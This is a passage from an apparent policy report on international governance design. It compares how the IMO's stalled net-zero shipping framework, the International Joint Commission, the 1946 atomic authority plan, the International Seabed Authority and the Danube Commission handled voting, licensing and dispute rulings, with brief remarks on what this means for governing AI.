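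Requiring explicit acceptance would probably have stopped the framework from taking effect without anyone having to vote against it. The IMO has indicated that explicit acceptance rarely succeeds, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*. The draft also set fixed dates based on a 16-month wait, starting with a first monitoring year that would begin on 1 January 2028. BIMCO could not rule out that some duties would have started before the amendment was in force.

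The committee never voted on this proposal, because Saudi Arabia called for an adjournment first. The Maritime Executive credits the idea to the IMO's secretariat, while Ship & Bunker says Singapore put the motion forward. On 17 October 2025, 57 states voted to adjourn for a year, 49 voted against and 21 abstained. China, which had openly supported the framework before the meeting, voted for the delay. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus, which had backed the draft in April, abstained.

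The framework's supporters had a harder task than its opponents, because adoption needs a two-thirds majority and adjournment only a simple one. If states had split the same way over adoption, the framework would have received 49 of 106 votes, or 46%. Even with the support of all 21 abstainers, it would have reached only 55%. The comparison is rough, since only parties to the treaty can vote on adoption and some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn may have wanted a better text rather than none.

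A narrow win would not have been safe either. Liberia and Panama, which both opposed the framework, have close to a third of the world's merchant tonnage on their registers, so they would have needed allies with only another sixth or so to block it during the objection period. Supporters worried that they could not win with enough authority, according to The Maritime Executive. The tonnage rule is meant to stop the IMO from imposing rules that the main shipping registers will not apply. In this case it gave a large say to two governments that were, by any ordinary measure, among the least powerful in the dispute.

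### Another year of talks

The United States chose to stay in the IMO and press its objections as a member. In February 2026 a US transport official warned at a conference in Athens that the organisation's future would be in danger if it adopted such decisions without explicit acceptance, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reports. In March the US government asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether.

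The committee declined to do that when it met in late April. It kept the framework as the basis for talks but let governments submit alternatives. *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026), in The Maritime Executive, put support at that point at 55 to 59 states, depending on who was counting. After a further round in September, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), in the same publication, cited observers who said at least two-thirds of the states backed central pricing and collection. These figures are hard to reconcile, and it remains unclear whether the supporters ever had the votes.

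They did not find out in December. The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adjourned session, but on the first morning of that week it gave the day to ordinary negotiations. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, had made clear he wanted to avoid another divisive vote. He also pointed out that any substantive change to the text would have to circulate for six months before adoption, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). This rule gives governments time to read a proposal, but it also delays any substantive compromise by half a year.

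The week ended with a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single limit would replace the two limits at first, then split into two at some later date, and all the numbers are still to be negotiated. Companies that missed the limit could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. One delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

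On 4 December the IMO postponed adoption until October 2027. If governments prefer the weaker text, they must first approve it in April, according to Arab News. They could technically still adopt the original version, although Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers this increasingly unlikely. No carbon price can now start before 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

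Most of the organised shipping industry supported regulation throughout. Before the December meeting, a coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, partly because they expected a patchwork of national and regional rules otherwise. Many of them had reservations about this text, but a drafter who prepared only for resistance from the regulated firms would have missed the main opposition.

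A body can also lose the loyalty of its members by failing to act, and the delay has provoked resistance from states that wanted stronger measures. Pacific island countries had originally asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already regarded the framework as a compromise. Tuvalu now says it is prepared to go to the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

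### The amendment that passed

While the framework stalled, the same committee kept amending the same annex. At its spring 2026 meeting it created an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, which covers waters up to 200 miles from the coasts of Greenland, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Ireland, the UK mainland, France, Spain and Portugal. Ships inside it will have to burn fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur and meet limits on nitrogen oxides. The amendment enters into force on 1 September 2027 and the area takes effect a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). The meeting closed on 1 May, so the amendment enters into force after exactly 16 months, the minimum period.

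This comparison is more useful than most because the control area and the framework were in the same package in October 2025. When the committee adjourned, the control area and two other uncontroversial changes were delayed too. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and predicted that a state would ask to have them adopted separately. Once the committee considered the control area on its own, the change passed under the ordinary procedure. So the members had not turned against tacit acceptance in general, and the United States and Saudi Arabia had not set out to paralyse the committee.

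The two measures differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. The control area raises no money and creates no new institution. It covers one region, and the coastal states there wanted it. Suitable fuel is already on the market, and shipowners know how these areas work because others exist, including one off North America that the United States helped to propose. The framework was global and pushed shipowners towards fuels that they mostly cannot buy yet. Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1% of what ships burn, and in October 2026 sustainable methanol in Singapore cost $48.47 per gigajoule, against $22.78 for conventional fuel.

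### The levy or the cost

One explanation for the framework's failure is that states will let a committee tighten limits without asking them again, but will not let it raise money and pay it out. The rival explanation is that the framework was too costly for powerful states, which would have fought any measure that costly.

The legal history favours the first. Some governments doubted from early on that an economic measure belonged in MARPOL. Under the treaty, a change to an annex must relate to that annex's substance, and a new annex needs explicit acceptance. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) notes that the drafters wrote the framework as a new chapter of Annex VI. This kept it within the tacit procedure. The IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could hold such a measure if the parties so decided, but this settled little because the parties disagreed about whether to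 do so. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations were still arguing in November 2026 that mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI.

Japan's position also fits. It has no oil export market to protect, yet it proposed replacing the central charge with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves. Much of the industry's concern also centred on the financial mechanism, according to Nick Brown, head of the ship-certification company Lloyd's Register, in Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026).

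Earlier IMO rules support the same conclusion. In 2011 the committee adopted the first compulsory efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, over the opposition of China and Saudi Arabia, and they took effect by tacit acceptance. Analysts expected its global sulphur limit, adopted in 2008 and applied from 2020, to add tens of billions of dollars a year to fuel bills. The committee could therefore pass a climate measure over powerful objections, and could also pass a costly rule. But neither rule is an ideal test, because neither involved a levy, the efficiency standards were fairly cheap, and the sulphur limit did not threaten long-run demand for oil.

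The opponents' demands are the best evidence for the cost explanation. In its March 2026 submission, the United States opposed the levy, all mandates and any restriction on fuel types, including crude oil and diesel. It proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers tried to weaken the fuel limits as well as the price. If the fund had been the only obstacle, negotiators in December could have removed it and left the limits alone, but they loosened both. A government with a purely legal objection to the scope of an annex would also have little reason to threaten other countries with tariffs.

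But cost does not explain the pattern of votes very well either. The EU and China both depend heavily on shipping, and both ended up supporting the framework, although China voted to adjourn. The oil exporters were too few to win the October 2025 vote by themselves and needed dozens of other states. Those states had a respectable reason to hesitate, because a UN levy was new, and a stronger reason in the American threats. Nobody knows how many would have hesitated without the threats.

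The two explanations most plausibly apply to different states. The United States and Saudi Arabia would probably have opposed any binding limit that pushed ships away from oil, with or without a fund. The levy helped them find a majority. The April 2027 talks may help separate the two explanations, since the investment option lets companies avoid the fund. If Japan and the other hesitant states accept the new text while the United States and Saudi Arabia still refuse, this reading will be more plausible. The press also reported in late November that Washington might accept a deal from 2029 if it avoided a carbon tax. If that is true, the levy mattered more to the Americans than their submission suggests.

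Under either explanation, it is safer for a drafter to put any fee or fund in the founding treaty, which states must ratify, and leave the numbers to the committee. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they ratified their fund separately. This approach does not make a costly measure cheaper, but it removes the argument that the committee has exceeded its mandate. It also keeps a major amendment from holding up minor ones.

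The American refusals of 2025 also show that an opt-out can contain a conflict when it removes most of what a government objects to. In July the US government rejected the health amendments by letter, which met most of its objections, and let everyone else proceed. Three months later it used tariff threats to stop the shipping framework for all members, although MARPOL also gave it a right to opt out. Opting out of the carbon price would have done little for the US, because most American imports arrive on foreign ships, which would still have paid the charge and passed it on.

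## Choosing who may issue and refuse licences

When a licensing body refuses a licence, the decision falls on a particular applicant, whose government may well take its side, whereas a committee's rule change affects every member at once. States have rarely given an international body the power to issue and refuse licences. The closest examples are a commission that approves dams on the waters between the United States and Canada, an atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946, and the organisation that issues contracts for mining the international seabed.

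| Step | International Joint Commission (1909) | Proposed atomic authority (1946) | International Seabed Authority (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A government, or a firm through its own government | States and firms, for the less dangerous activities only | A member state, or a firm that a member state sponsors |
| Who reviews | A board of engineers, half from each country | The authority's own scientists | A commission of 41 experts |
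| Who decides | Six commissioners, three from each country, by majority | The authority, under voting rules that nobody settled | A council of 36 states |
| Who can appeal | Nobody | Not settled | Contractors and sponsored applicants, to a chamber of an international tribunal |
| What happened | It still approves works | States never created it | It has issued exploration contracts, but nobody has mined |

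### Dams on the US-Canadian border

The United States and Britain, acting for Canada, created the International Joint Commission (IJC) in the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. A dam or diversion in boundary waters that would change the water level across the border needs the commission's approval as well as the home government's. A power company applies to its own government, which forwards the application. The commission then takes comments, holds public hearings and usually asks a board of engineers to study the effects.

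The treaty gives the commissioners an order of priority: drinking water and sanitation, then shipping, then power and irrigation. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as the levels at which an operator must hold a lake. If the works will raise the water level across the border, the commissioners must require protection or compensation for the people harmed there.

Approval takes four of the commission's six votes, so at least one commissioner from each country must agree. If the vote splits three to three, the works are not approved, and the two governments try to settle the matter themselves. Commissioners have split along national lines only a handful of times in more than a century. But the governments can keep hard cases from the commission. The treaty lets them authorise works by special agreement instead, and in 1961 they agreed to the big Columbia River dams in a separate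 treaty. Lake Michigan does not count as a boundary water because it lies wholly inside the United States, so Chicago can divert water from it without the commission's approval.

An approved project does not always go ahead. In 1942 the commission let the city of Seattle raise Ross Dam, which would have flooded part of the Skagit Valley in British Columbia, provided that the city and the province agreed on compensation. They agreed in 1967, but by then many British Columbians wanted to keep the valley. After years of protest, the two countries signed a treaty in 1984 that left the dam at its old height, and the province now supplies Seattle with the electricity that a higher dam would have generated. The protesters, who had no vote on the commission and no right of appeal, won by persuading their own government.

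Either government can also ask the commission for a report on any problem along the border, though they nearly always ask together. The reports are not binding. In 1931 the commission recommended a payment of $350,000 for damage that fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had done to farms in Washington State. The US government rejected the sum as too low.

Under the treaty, the commission can settle such disputes by binding arbitration if both governments consent and the US Senate approves, but the two governments have never used this option. When they wanted a binding award in the Trail case, they set up a special tribunal in 1935. So even two friendly neighbours preferred to choose their judges for one known dispute rather than submit it to the commission.

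### High water on Lake Ontario

The commission's best-known approval covers a 1950s power dam on the St Lawrence River that controls how fast water leaves Lake Ontario. The commission sets the rules for the dam's outflow, and in December 2016, after about 16 years of study and hearings and with both governments' consent, it adopted new ones called Plan 2014. These let the lake rise and fall more naturally to restore wetlands. The commission's own studies predicted somewhat higher costs for shoreline property owners, and the plan included no fund to compensate them.

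Plan 2014 took effect in January 2017. That May the lake reached its highest level since records began in 1918, and in June 2019 it rose slightly higher, to about 75.9 metres above sea level. Both floods damaged homes and businesses along the shore. Residents on the New York side and their elected representatives blamed the plan, and in October 2019 the state sued the commission for damages.

The evidence mostly supports the rival explanation, that the weather caused the high water. The commission's board calculated that the old rules would have produced nearly the same peaks. A body's defence of its own plan deserves some suspicion, but Lake Erie, which drains into Lake Ontario and has no dam to regulate its level, also set a record in 2019. The board also had little room to act. Lowering Lake Ontario by one centimetre in a week meant releasing about 310 extra cubic metres of water per second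 towards Montreal, where the Ottawa River was already flooding homes.

The resistance had some effect. The commission kept control of the dam despite the lawsuit, but three new American commissioners took office in May 2019, with a former New York state legislator as their chair. The commission later let its board release more water than the plan called for. It also ordered a review of the plan, which stayed in force during the review. A body that keeps adjusting a licence after granting it will be blamed when something goes wrong, even if rain is the main cause.

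### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. A State Department committee led by Under Secretary Dean Acheson prepared the American position. It turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of their technical ideas. The US government published the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

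The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If states may run such plants, inspectors have to find out where all the output goes and, in effect, what the operators intend. The report therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium ores and own the plants that could make bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would then break the treaty, whatever its operators intended. The consultants also thought that good scientists would rather run laboratories than inspect other people's.

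Licensing covered only the safer activities. States and firms could run small research reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority supplied in a form that was hard to turn into weapons. The authority would also spread its own plants across many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a large lead. Other governments would have a year or more to respond before it had a stock of bombs.

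President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch toughened it by adding guaranteed punishment for violators, which no state could use its Security Council veto to escape. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the veto clause did more harm than good. If a great power seized the plants, the others would be facing a war, and the voting rules would not determine their response.

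Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. At the end of December the UN commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, which the Soviet Union never gave.

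### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet diplomats objected to inspection, international ownership and the loss of the veto, but they gave some ground on inspection and the veto. Gromyko called inspection incompatible with state sovereignty in July 1946, but in June 1947 his government offered periodic inspection of declared plants and special investigations where there was suspicion. The Western majority reasonably replied that inspectors who mostly visited declared plants would miss the secret ones. In December 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to a control body's daily work, though he still wanted it for decisions about punishment.

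The Soviet Union did not change its position on ownership. An authority that owned the mines and reactors would have decided where to build them and how much atomic power each country got. Soviet leaders expected to be outvoted in it, and they were probably right, since they had only one reliable ally among the twelve members of the UN commission. The order of the steps made this worse, because foreign experts would have surveyed Soviet uranium deposits early on, while the United States still had its bombs.

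The evidence for general distrust is what both governments were doing at the time. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, a few days before the UN commission voted. The United States was hardly more trusting. It tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information so tightly that even Britain lost access.

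This plan's terms on ownership and timing probably made it impossible for Moscow to accept, but a milder plan would most likely have failed too, because neither government was ready to stop building bombs on the other's promise. The Soviet concessions did not lead to serious bargaining over a narrower plan, as they should have if the specific objections had been the main obstacle.

The two explanations also overlap, because a government that expects its enemies to outvote it has a good reason to want a veto. Distrust therefore made every clause harder to accept. In the terms of the earlier model, the Soviet Union expected the body to be so biased that giving it any discretion was not worthwhile. Later atomic treaties left the plants with states and gave an international agency only the job of inspecting them.

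### Contracts for the international seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, has controlled mining there since the convention took effect in 1994. Most of the interest is in nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese and lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. An application goes through these steps:

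1. A member state applies, or a firm that a member state sponsors. For nodules, the applicant typically has to offer two areas of equal estimated value. The ISA grants a contract for one and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own future mining company, the Enterprise.
2. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the council elects, reviews the plan of work and makes a recommendation.
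3. The council of 36 states decides. If the commission recommends approval, the council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If it does nothing, normally for 60 days, the plan counts as approved.
4. A sponsored applicant that the ISA turns down, or a contractor in a dispute with it, can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These judges may not substitute their own judgment for the ISA's on matters of discretion.

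Three of the voting groups have only four members each: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. Two states in any one of these groups can therefore save an application that the other 34 want to refuse. Which side needs a majority can matter as much as who votes, since a tied vote stops a dam at the IJC but lets the applicant go ahead at the ISA.

The ISA finds it much harder to adopt rules than to approve contracts. Its council has been working on mining regulations since 2014, but it has to adopt them by consensus, so a single member can hold them up. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the benefit-sharing provisions remain unsettled and that members disagree about which kinds of deposit the rules would cover.

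Any member whose firm wants to mine can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. Nauru, a Pacific island state, did so in 2021, and the council missed the deadline. It would still have to consider an application, but nobody has submitted one. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría count 32 exploration contracts since 2001, one of which the holder gave up.

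### The American objections and the changes of 1994

The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and President Reagan refused to sign it. He accepted most of it, but not the part on seabed mining. He objected that future miners had no assured access and that firms would have to hand over technology. The United States also had no guaranteed seat on the council. The most serious constitutional problem was that other states could amend the mining provisions after some years and bind the United States without its consent.

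Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, license American firms to explore and mine in international waters. Congress meant it as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. In the same year the United States and seven allies, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, agreed not to license overlapping sites. For a while this group looked like a rival to the body the convention would create.

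In 1994 states met nearly all of Reagan's objections in an implementing agreement. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production, and it cancelled the special amendment procedure. It also introduced the voting groups and the rule that makes refusals difficult. The United States, as the country with the largest economy in 1994, was guaranteed a seat on the council for as long as it was a member. That seat is still reserved. In July 2026 Italy won a place in the group of large consumers on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

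All seven allies had joined the convention by 1998, but the United States, the country the changes were mainly designed for, has not. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, but a US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on the convention. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block it. The objections of 1982 were therefore real, and meeting them brought in most of the states that had raised them. But a treaty that satisfies a country's diplomats may still be blocked by a minority of its legislators.

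### The American permits since 2025

The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, holds ISA exploration contracts through two subsidiaries. Nauru sponsors one of them, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). TMC had planned to apply to the ISA for a mining contract in June 2025, but in March it announced that it would instead apply to the US government through a new American subsidiary. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining in international as well as American waters, and the new subsidiary applied soon afterwards.

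NOAA then issued a rule in January 2026 that lets a firm apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, which allows mining, at the same time. TMC's subsidiary filed a combined application the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of this area overlap with the ISA contract areas of the subsidiary's two sister companies.

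The application must pass several stages. In May 2026, NOAA found that the application contained the required information. The next stage is certification, in which the agency decides whether the firm has the money and technical ability to do the work and whether its plans are adequate. NOAA first expected to decide by the end of October. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that in November the company gave the new date as mid-December 2026.

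Certification would not allow TMC to mine. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* explains that NOAA would still have to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take public comments and finish the statement before making a final decision. In May the company expected all of this to be done by March 2027, little more than three months after a December certification. Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, was more cautious at an industry conference in Japan, where he promised the first mining permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

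Two conservation groups filed the first legal challenge on 30 September 2026, after NOAA certified a separate TMC application that covers only exploration. They argue that the agency withheld documents that the 1980 act requires it to make public, including studies of the environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Although the United States has left the ISA's procedures, its domestic procedures still apply, and they give environmental groups a right to sue that they lack at the ISA.

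NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, which each state may exercise with reasonable regard for the others. The ISA and the European Commission dispute this. The convention does not bind the United States, so the argument depends on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Near-universal membership of the convention suggests that its ban on unilateral mining has become customary international law. But the United States has openly claimed the freedom to mine unilaterally since 1980, and a state that persistently objects while a custom forms is usually not bound by it. Critics of the American position can also point to the country's 1994 signature, which created the usual duty not to undermine the treaty.

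### The Authority's response

The ISA has no power over NOAA, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to find out whether contractors were still meeting their obligations, which include accepting the ISA's control over seabed mining. In January 2026 the secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, asked 21 contractors to report anything that might amount to a breach. None of them reported anything. Two also said the request was unlawful because the commission already had a process for checking compliance.

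NORI and TOML then sued the ISA, in the first case a contractor had brought before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. They complained that the commission had singled them out for "possible non-compliance" without warning them or explaining why. The ISA argued that the chamber had no jurisdiction because the inquiry was within the ISA's discretion.

On 18 July the chamber unanimously rejected this argument for the time being. It said it would not judge how the ISA used its discretion, but fair procedure was a separate question, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). It ordered the ISA to explain its questions and procedures to the two firms so they could reply properly.

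The chamber refused to suspend the inquiry and has not yet ruled on the main claims. The Metals Company (TMC) nevertheless treated the orders as a victory. In *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), its chief executive, Gerard Barron, praised "strong institutions, accountability, and the rule of law". At the time, TMC's American subsidiary was seeking a permit that the ISA considers illegal.

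That same month, the council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. Greenpeace, which attended as an observer, objected that NORI's data had gone into the American application and asked whether the firm was acting in good faith. The question was relevant because the 1994 agreement requires the ISA to extend a contract if the holder has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control.

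Most of the council preferred to keep the extension and the inquiry separate. France, Germany and several other members said that approval would not limit what the ISA could do after the inquiry. There was also a practical argument for the extension, since the ISA would have lost its only legal hold over NORI if it had let the contract lapse. But TMC now has a claim under both systems and has faced no penalty for using the second.

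The ISA has not moved quickly since then. The council gave the commission until mid-2027 to provide NORI and TOML with the information they are owed, so the United States could issue a permit before the ISA has finished explaining its questions. The wider membership did not agree to ask the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention, but it did agree, without dissent, that only the ISA may regulate mining in the area.

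The ISA could have avoided some of this delay by settling in advance how it would investigate a contractor, and what notice and time to reply the contractor would get. NORI and TOML would then have had far fewer grounds to sue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) interprets the chamber's orders as a sign that effective regulation and fair procedure belong to the same legal order. A licensing body that works out its enforcement procedure during its first serious case gives the accused firm an easy defence.

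### Licensing around an international body

The United States could start issuing its own permits because it had never joined the convention and already had a licensing law and an agency to run it. It had been in this position since 1994, but for 30 years no American firm made serious use of it. Lockheed Martin still holds two of the licences from 1984 and has never mined under them. In 2013 its British subsidiary took out an ISA contract sponsored by the United Kingdom. An American licence evidently did not give the company enough security for an investment as large as seabed mining requires.

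By 2025 the US government had a strategic reason to act, because China refines most of the world's cobalt and many other minerals. The ISA also had nothing to offer a firm that was ready to mine, since its rules were unfinished after more than a decade. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause, and in their view the delay protects the seabed, so many ISA members would not call it a failure. But delay works as a refusal only if the applicant cannot apply elsewhere. TMC could apply to the US government, and it needed only an American subsidiary to qualify.

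A treaty could discourage that move by binding a contractor's whole corporate group, so that an unauthorised application by one subsidiary would put the others' contracts at risk. The ISA is now discussing related ideas, including statements of liability from parent companies, though it would have been easier to write them into the first contracts.

The most important condition is that a state can carry out the activity without other states' help. Neither the United States nor Canada can run the St Lawrence dam alone, because half of it stands in each country and water held back on one side soon rises on the other. The Soviet Union could mine uranium and build reactors on territory it controlled, so in practice it didn't need the other powers' consent. A mining ship in the middle of the Pacific doesn't need any state's territory, at least until it has to unload.

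The convention's members still have some influence at that point, because they are barred from recognising anyone's title to minerals taken outside the ISA's system. TMC's shipping partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, which is a member. TMC also says it may use existing processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States. If the nodules pass through a member's port or refinery, that government can turn them away, provided it is willing to antagonise the United States. If the United States can provide the ships, refineries and buyers itself, the members can do little more than protest. For AI, the closest equivalent would be the supply of advanced chips.

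The United States has shown that a powerful state can open a second licensing office. It has accepted applications and certified one for exploration, but it has not yet issued a permit to mine, and no firm has sold a cargo. It is still unknown whether banks, insurers and metal buyers will treat US permits as good title, though Lockheed Martin's long wait suggests that they may hesitate.

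## Choosing who may judge disputes and violations

Once a body has rules and licences, someone has to decide whether a state or an operator has broken them. The treaty must settle who decides, whether the decision is binding, whether the loser can appeal, and what happens if the loser does not comply.

Government delegates, technical experts and independent judges all rule on disputes and violations. Delegates know what their governments will accept, but they usually vote as instructed. Experts can establish whether a plant has enriched more uranium than it declared, but they have no special skill in interpreting an ambiguous treaty. Independent judges have that skill and don't take instructions, but their independence worries governments.

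A binding decision creates a legal duty, while an advisory opinion only states the law for the parties. An appeal can correct mistakes and make a loss easier to accept, but it takes time. A treaty can fix a penalty in advance, such as the loss of voting rights, or leave other states to decide whether to act. A fixed penalty is harder for a powerful violator to escape, but judges who know the penalty will follow may hesitate to find a violation.

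| | European Commission of the Danube (1856) | ICAO Council (1944) | IAEA board (1957) | WTO Appellate Body (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The Commission's own officials | Delegates of a few dozen states | Delegates of 35 states, using inspectors' reports | Seven independent members, three to a case |
| Who is on trial | Ships and their crews | States | States | States |
| Appeal | No agreed route for Romania or the other states | To the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal | Arbitration for some disputes, but not over a finding that the agency cannot verify a state's material | None, since it hears the appeals itself |
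| Consequences | Penalties that the Commission imposed itself | Loss of votes for states, closed airspace for airlines | A report to the Security Council, which decides what to do | Trade retaliation by the winner, with the WTO's permission |
| What happened | Romania took over most of its work from 1938 | Russia is appealing against its first full judgment | Inspectors cannot enter Iran's bombed sites | It has been unable to hear cases since 2019 |

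### Foreign river police in Romania

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, created the European Commission of the Danube to keep the mouths of the river open to shipping. The historian Constantin Ardeleanu described it to Radio Romania International as the world's second international organisation, after the one for the Rhine. The treaty gave it two years, but its members repeatedly extended its term and its territory.

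Miron (2014), in *The Modernity of the 1927 PCIJ Advisory Opinion*, describes how the European Commission of the Danube came to levy taxes and run its own police force and courts. It could set criminal penalties, and its regulations applied directly to anyone who used the river. It appointed its own officials, who had something close to diplomatic immunity. The same institution therefore made the rules, enforced them and judged violations.

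The Commission did all this on what became Romanian territory. Romania won its independence in 1878, but when the great powers met in London in 1883, they offered it only a consultative role. They also extended the Commission's authority upstream from the port of Galatz to the port of Braila, and Romania never signed the treaty. Until the First World War, both sides relied on an unwritten compromise.

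After the war the Commission's four members were Britain, France, Italy and Romania. In 1921 its inspector of navigation used his police and judicial powers after a collision in the port of Galatz, and the Romanian delegate objected that he had no such powers there. The Commission told the inspector not to use them for the time being, but it protested whenever the Romanian authorities acted instead. Talks on a compromise failed, and in September 1924 Britain took the matter to the League of Nations.

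Romania accepted that the Commission could carry out engineering works to keep the channel navigable, but denied that it had any "normative" power to tax, police or judge. Romania also argued that a port belonged to the national authorities from bank to bank, and placed the edge of the port of Galatz six and a half nautical miles downstream.

The League sent three investigators, from Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1925 they read the case records, questioned pilots and port captains, and took a boat from Galatz to Braila. They concluded that the Commission had exercised judicial powers all the way to Braila before the war and that Romania's delegate had gone along with it. Romania rejected their conclusions and refused to accept a binding judgment from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. It agreed only to request an advisory opinion, which it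 would not have to follow.

The court gave its opinion in December 1927 by nine votes to one, according to the International Water Law Project's *Case Relating to the Jurisdiction of the European Commission of the Danube*. The Romanian deputy judge cast the dissenting vote. The opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) relies heavily on a 1921 treaty that Romania had ratified. That treaty preserved the Commission's pre-war powers and extended them to Braila, where a second commission took over. Romania could therefore no longer rely on not having signed in 1883.

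The court held that the Commission had the same powers above Galatz as below it. The Commission was not a state, so it had only the functions that the treaties gave it, but it could exercise those "to their full extent". In the ports, it and Romania would divide jurisdiction by function rather than by territory.

Miron sees this opinion as the origin of the principle that an international organisation has only the powers its members confer, and as the first hint of the doctrine of implied powers. She also says the court found that a state can enlarge an organisation's powers by tacitly accepting what it does. That reading is less secure, because the words she quotes come from the court's summary of the investigators' report. Even so, a drafter should be careful with any clause that preserves a body's "existing powers", since a state that ratifies it may be consenting to unwritten practices.

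Romania had lost on nearly every point, but it kept negotiating. In August 1938 Britain and France signed an arrangement at Sinaia that handed almost all administration in the delta to Romania. UK Parliament's *Arrangement and Final Protocol relative to the Exercise of the Powers* (1938) records that the arrangement took effect in May 1939 and that Germany and Italy also joined. In 1948 a conference in Belgrade replaced the Commission with a new one, which is made up of riverside states and cannot take binding decisions. The Soviet delegate told Britain, France and the United States that "the door is open for you to leave", and all three later refused to sign.

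Miron blames the decline mainly on the strengthening of state sovereignty. The timing suggests that power politics mattered at least as much. Germany had annexed Austria in March 1938, and Britain and France probably cared more about Romania's goodwill than about policing its ports.

The Rhine commission went through the same wars and still makes binding rules, though states have reduced its means. Its decisions need unanimity and a state can opt out of them, whereas on the Danube three distant powers could outvote the country whose ports they were policing. Courts of the riverside states try navigation offences on the Rhine, and the losing party can appeal to the commission.

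*The Significance of the Legislative Resolutions of International Organizations* (Skubiszewski, 1965) cites a warning that a majority decision pulls an organisation apart if the outvoted minority refuses to recognise it. The warning fits Romania, which had a grievance from the start and got the opportunity to act on it in 1938. An AI treaty could follow the Rhine system by letting national courts try firms in the first instance, with an appeal to an international panel.

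### Diplomats as judges

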